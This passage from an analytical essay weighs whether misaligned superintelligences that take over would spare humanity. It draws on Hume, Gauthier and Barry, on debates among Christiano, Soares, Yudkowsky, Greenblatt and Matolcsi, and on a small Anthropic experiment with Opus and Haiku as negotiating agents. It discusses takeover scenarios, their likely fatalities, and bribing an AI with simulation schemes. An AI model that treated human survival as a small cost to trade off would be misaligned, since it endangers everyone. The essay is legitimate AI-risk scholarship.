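People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. A broken folding bicycle, with the same owner and buyer, sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference once Anthropic had adjusted for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction.

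This was a small experiment among colleagues who volunteered, and it tests only negotiating skill. Haiku's client still got $38 because nobody could take the bicycle without the owner's agreement, and Opus would have got nothing for a client with no bicycle. By assumption, H negotiates as well as anyone, so it would avoid Haiku's losses. But if A and B can get 99 units without H, even the best negotiator can't win H more than 1.

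Negotiating skill is also hard to judge from outside. The participants rated the deals about equally fair whichever model had made them, averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. People who sent an AI to negotiate with superintelligences might have just as much trouble telling whether it had got them a good deal.

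## Why the strong might give a share they do not owe

In the example where S could use the Earth or spare it, S would have spared the Earth for nothing in return if it had even slightly preferred to. That would have been a *gift*, meaning a share that S gives H even though H could not make S lose anything by refusing. H has little leverage in most of the cases so far, so it matters whether the weak can expect gifts. Philosophers have debated a similar question since the eighteenth century.

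### Hume's weaker creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or retaliate. He thought that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that justice would not apply to them and they could own nothing. He wrote that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

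For Hume, justice is a set of conventions, chiefly about property, that people keep because everyone gains from them. The strong would gain nothing by extending those conventions to creatures too weak to resist. Such creatures could hope only for gentle treatment, and Hume's own examples give little reason to count on it. He said that Europeans, tempted by their superiority over Native Americans, had thrown off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice. He thought women did better, although men were strong enough to keep them in slavery, because women could usually break up the men's "confederacy". But that is leverage of the kind H would have if A and B fell out.

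David Gauthier built a theory on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argues that morality is the set of limits that rational, self-interested people would accept in a bargain because each does better if all comply. With two parties, his rule for dividing the gains gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's. But his starting point for the bargain excludes anything a party could get by making others worse off. Under that restriction, S could not use the 98 units it could seize as its fallback.

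Gauthier explained why the strong might accept this with a story about masters and slaves. Whips and guards are expensive, so the masters agree to give them up and the slaves agree to keep serving voluntarily. Once the guards have gone, the former slaves see no reason to serve. A bargain that starts from coercion lasts only as long as the coercion, so anyone who wants willing cooperation needs a fairer starting point. But S wants land and energy, which it can take without anyone's cooperation. Gauthier accepted that the powerless, including animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities, fall "beyond the pale" of a morality tied to mutual benefit.

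The political philosopher Brian Barry called such theories "justice as mutual advantage". In *Theories of Justice* (1989), he objected that they leave out those with nothing to offer, whereas people ordinarily think that justice matters most where power is most unequal. He preferred "justice as impartiality", in which fair rules are those that nobody could reasonably reject, however weak they are. Humans would have a strong claim under such rules, but the rules motivate only agents who want to justify their conduct to others. Even if Barry is right about what S owes, H would get nothing unless S had its own motive to give it a share.

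### How little would be enough

A weak motive could be enough if the gift were small enough. Suppose the 100 units are everything S could ever reach. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that each year's delay in setting out for the stars puts three more galaxies out of reach, about one part in five billion of the total, which implies some 15 billion reachable galaxies. The single unit that H got in several earlier examples would be 150 million galaxies. Even 0.055 units would be about eight million, far more than humanity would need to live on.

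An AI that spared people would lose resources almost entirely through delay, since the fastest way to build up industry might make the Earth uninhabitable. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, estimated the loss in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 post by Soares. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI by about a month, and that killing people would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources.

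Ryan Greenblatt gives similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks S would probably give up less than a billionth of the total, or 0.0000001 units, by preserving the Earth, and perhaps a trillionth by keeping people only as uploads, which are simulations of their brains. The estimates are higher if aliens are expanding towards us and would claim whatever S was late to reach. In that case, Matolcsi estimates in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, S would lose no more than one part in 100 million from a year's delay.

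Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development conclude that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky answered them in 2024 in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us. (The gap would have to follow the Earth around its orbit. Leaving a whole ring open would cost nearly 100,000 times as much.)

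Yudkowsky compares asking superintelligences for a small share to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he will pay. Even if he spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more things than that to spend it on.

S would give humanity even a small share only if it wanted to, and a completely indifferent S would have small reasons to refuse. Soares mentions the energy stored in living things and the risk that people would build another superintelligence to compete with S. One commenter replied that several superintelligent police officers for every human would use few resources compared with feeding that human. Both of Soares's reasons are probably real, but so weak that a slight preference in either direction would outweigh them.

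### An AI that cares a little

Christiano's case for hope starts from that last point. If sparing humans takes a billionth of S's resources, S will do it as long as it values their survival more than that billionth. People care that much about many things they barely think about. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend much more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects most minds to have messy preferences too, and sees many ways in which an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it.

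Yudkowsky thinks that human kindness came from a series of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, lived mostly among allies, could not keep exact accounts of who owed what, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano summarises this view as giving aliens perhaps a 5 per cent chance of turning out nice and an AI almost none. But he argues that if ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have had some of their own. AIs, for instance, learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and in settings where kindness to humans is rewarded.

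Soares replies, in *Niceness is unnatural*, that human niceness has many details, which a very different mind would fill in differently. In a later exchange with Christiano, he conceded that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thought there were too many ways to get this wrong. An AI might grant everyone's wishes literally, so that only the most careful people survived what they asked for. It might have to decide whether a baby that doesn't want to grow up should age. Christiano answered that someone trying to help a weaker species would notice if it hated the help, and would try something else. The discussion made Soares somewhat more inclined to expect that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

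The caring Christiano has in mind is close to what Carlsmith calls niceness in *Being nicer than Clippy*. A nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight in themselves, and helps them on their own terms when that takes few resources. Carlsmith also describes respect for boundaries, which demands less. He thinks a human who woke up in a peaceful civilisation that spent all its resources on paperclips should leave it mostly alone, however dull paperclips are. S could spare the Earth for that reason without being fond of anyone on it. But Carlsmith points out that in Yudkowsky's scenario only hard power and ethics can make a boundary hold, and the AIs have all the power and no ethics, so humans' boundaries would be as insecure as the possessions of Hume's creatures.

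Greenblatt estimates there is about an 85 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either from its own preferences or because others would pay it to. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because the AI was very impatient or never got around to such a minor task. Overall, he estimates that a takeover would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average, many of them during the takeover itself.

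One reader of his essay put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader argued that if developers could make an AI care about real people, rather than a distorted substitute, it would probably not have taken over. This is a serious objection to relying on kindness left over from failed training, though an AI might also acquire a mild concern for people that its developers never intended. Nobody has measurements to support either estimate.

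Rivalry between superintelligences is a bigger danger to small gifts. Suppose A and B are racing for the 100 units, each with an even chance of winning. If A loses a few days by limiting damage to the Earth, its chance might fall from 50 to 49 per cent. That would lower A's expected winnings by one unit, ten million times the billionth of the total that a single S would give up to spare humans. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

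If A and B both limit their use of the Earth, however, the odds stay even and each loses almost nothing. They need an agreement, and H could propose it, draft it and watch for cheating. This may be the best use of a seat when several strong parties each care a little but would lose too much by acting alone.

### Not knowing who is strongest

A superintelligence that cares nothing for humans may still be unsure whether it will meet something stronger, perhaps a much older civilisation from another part of the universe. It might therefore follow a rule that the strong spare the weak, hoping that anything stronger does the same. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* lists uncertainty about how other powerful beings would respond among the reasons for an AI to leave people a small share. An agent that doesn't know whether it will be the strong or the weak party has a selfish reason to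 adopt something like Barry's impartial rules.

The strength of this reason depends on how much S could get back under the rule. Suppose the rule requires a strong party to leave a weak one a billionth of the strong party's resources. S gives up a billionth of its 100 units. If an equally rich but stronger power later defeated S, S would get back a billionth of 100 units. An S that valued every unit equally would follow the rule only if it thought it more likely than not that it would be defeated by such a power. If the stronger power were a thousand times richer, S would get back a thousand times more, and a chance of about one in a thousand would be enough. An S that mainly wanted to survive would follow the rule even if the chance were much smaller.

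This argument requires the stronger power's mercy toward S to depend on S's mercy toward the weak. Soares doubts that it would, since he expects few powerful agents to punish anyone for exploiting the weak (the "cooperate" rock). A power that was certain of being the strongest would also have no selfish reason to follow the rule. If S expected such a power to ignore the rule, S would gain nothing by following it either.

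Christiano mentions another route, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Its supporters reason that an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents far away will choose, so each would do better by giving a little weight to what the others want. Christiano thinks this would be enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation. Soares says that ECL has looked like mumbo-jumbo to him whenever he has tried to examine it closely.

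### Payment from aliens and simulators

Soares does consider it plausible that an AI would scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens who would pay for the scans. Some aliens might give the people a new home. He objects to calling this a trade between humanity and the AI, because humanity would have lost everything and would depend on the competence and compassion of strangers. At most, humanity's part in the sale would be to convince the buyers that the scans were genuine.

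Matolcsi proposes a payment from humans instead. If people in some possible worlds build an AI that shares their values, they could run many simulations of civilisations like ours at the moment when a misaligned AI takes over. If the simulated AI leaves people free on Earth and alters itself so that it can never harm them, the simulators would reward it with ten real planets. A misaligned AI in the real world would have to wonder whether it was in one of these simulations.

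Let p be the probability that the AI is in a simulation. By sparing the Earth, the AI gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it isn't. It should therefore spare the Earth if 10p is greater than 1 − p, which is true whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Matolcsi insists this is an offer and not a threat, since the simulators would never make an uncooperative AI worse off than if they hadn't created it. An AI that ignored threats on principle could still accept the offer.

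Soares replies that simulators might want anything, and could just as well reward an AI for building giant gold obelisks. He also argues that a superintelligence could tell it was in the real world, for example by solving problems that would need more computing power than a simulation could supply. Matolcsi answers that successful humans would have an unusually good reason to simulate this moment, and that an AI would have to bind itself before it was clever enough to run such tests, and would fail if it started testing.

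It is harder to say how much the successful worlds could offer. Soares puts a star system at 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, which is about the chance of winning 80 coin tosses in a row, though he says 75 or so. Ord's count of galaxies, at 100 billion stars each, gives a fraction nearer 10⁻²¹, or about 70 tosses. If S valued every star equally, it would give one up only for at least that chance of gaining everything else.

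Soares applies the same arithmetic to humanity's chances of success. If our world is 75 lucky coin tosses away from a good outcome, the worlds that succeeded would struggle to secure a single star for those that failed, even if they gave up everything they had. Matolcsi replies that an AI only has to believe that some civilisation like ours succeeded, so the chance can be measured from 200 years ago, when it was much higher.

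Another critic argued that the number of simulations makes no difference, because the losing AI could also run simulations, in which AIs that ignore humans do well. If humans had a probability q of winning, they could bargain for a share of roughly q in the worlds they lost, as parties do when they settle instead of fighting. If q were one in 10,000, that share would be about 0.01 units, or 100,000 times what sparing the Earth would take. If q were the chance of calling 75 coin tosses correctly, the share would be far too small to spare the Earth.

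S would give such a share in exchange for what people offer in worlds where humans won, and H's seat in the losing world does not increase what those people can offer.

### What H can add to a gift

H can do more when S has some motive of its own but doesn't know how to act on it. Soares considers the difficulty of specifying what humans want a serious obstacle for human negotiators. He imagines a person who asks a paperclip-making AI to turn half the universe into diamonds. The AI asks what a diamond is, and "four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern" leaves so much open that the result might be worthless to the person. "What is good for humans" would be much harder to define. Asking the AI to make people smarter and then consult them would still require specifying which changes would leave their values intact.

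By assumption, H already understands what people want and can express it in terms S can use. Matolcsi thinks people don't need this precision if they only want S to leave them alone, because AIs are good at predicting what people would approve of. He is probably right about survival. H's help would matter more for anything beyond survival, such as how to treat people who want contradictory things, or what should happen to those who would rather die than live as uploads.

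H could also show S how few resources the gift would take. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive together needs about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. H could design a shelter, or a schedule that moved the most polluting industry to another planet first, and S could check the figures.

Suppose S would give up three billionths of its resources for a future that people actually want, and nothing for a botched one. Working alone, it would expect to spend two billionths and have a one-in-two chance of success. The attempt would be worth one and a half billionths to S on average, which is less than it costs, so S doesn't try. But if H tells S exactly what people want and finds a way to provide it for one billionth, S gains two billionths by going ahead, and people survive because H had a seat.

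H has some leverage in this case by the definition in use here, since S would lose two billionths by refusing to listen. But H would find it hard to get anything in return for its advice. It could threaten to stay silent unless S gave people more, but S would know that a faithful representative would not let everyone die for the sake of an extra billionth. S might also learn what it needed by studying people directly, and once it knew what people want and how to provide it, it would not need anyone's consent to leave them alone.

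Reliability matters more here than it did in bargaining over a surplus. H has a reason to exaggerate what people need, so its advice is useful only if S can tell that it is honest. If S believed that H was exaggerating, it might give nothing. The sceptic's fourth premise, that reliability changes nothing, therefore fails when S cares a little and is unsure how to help. If S doesn't care at all, even a perfect and honest description of what humans want is of no use to it.
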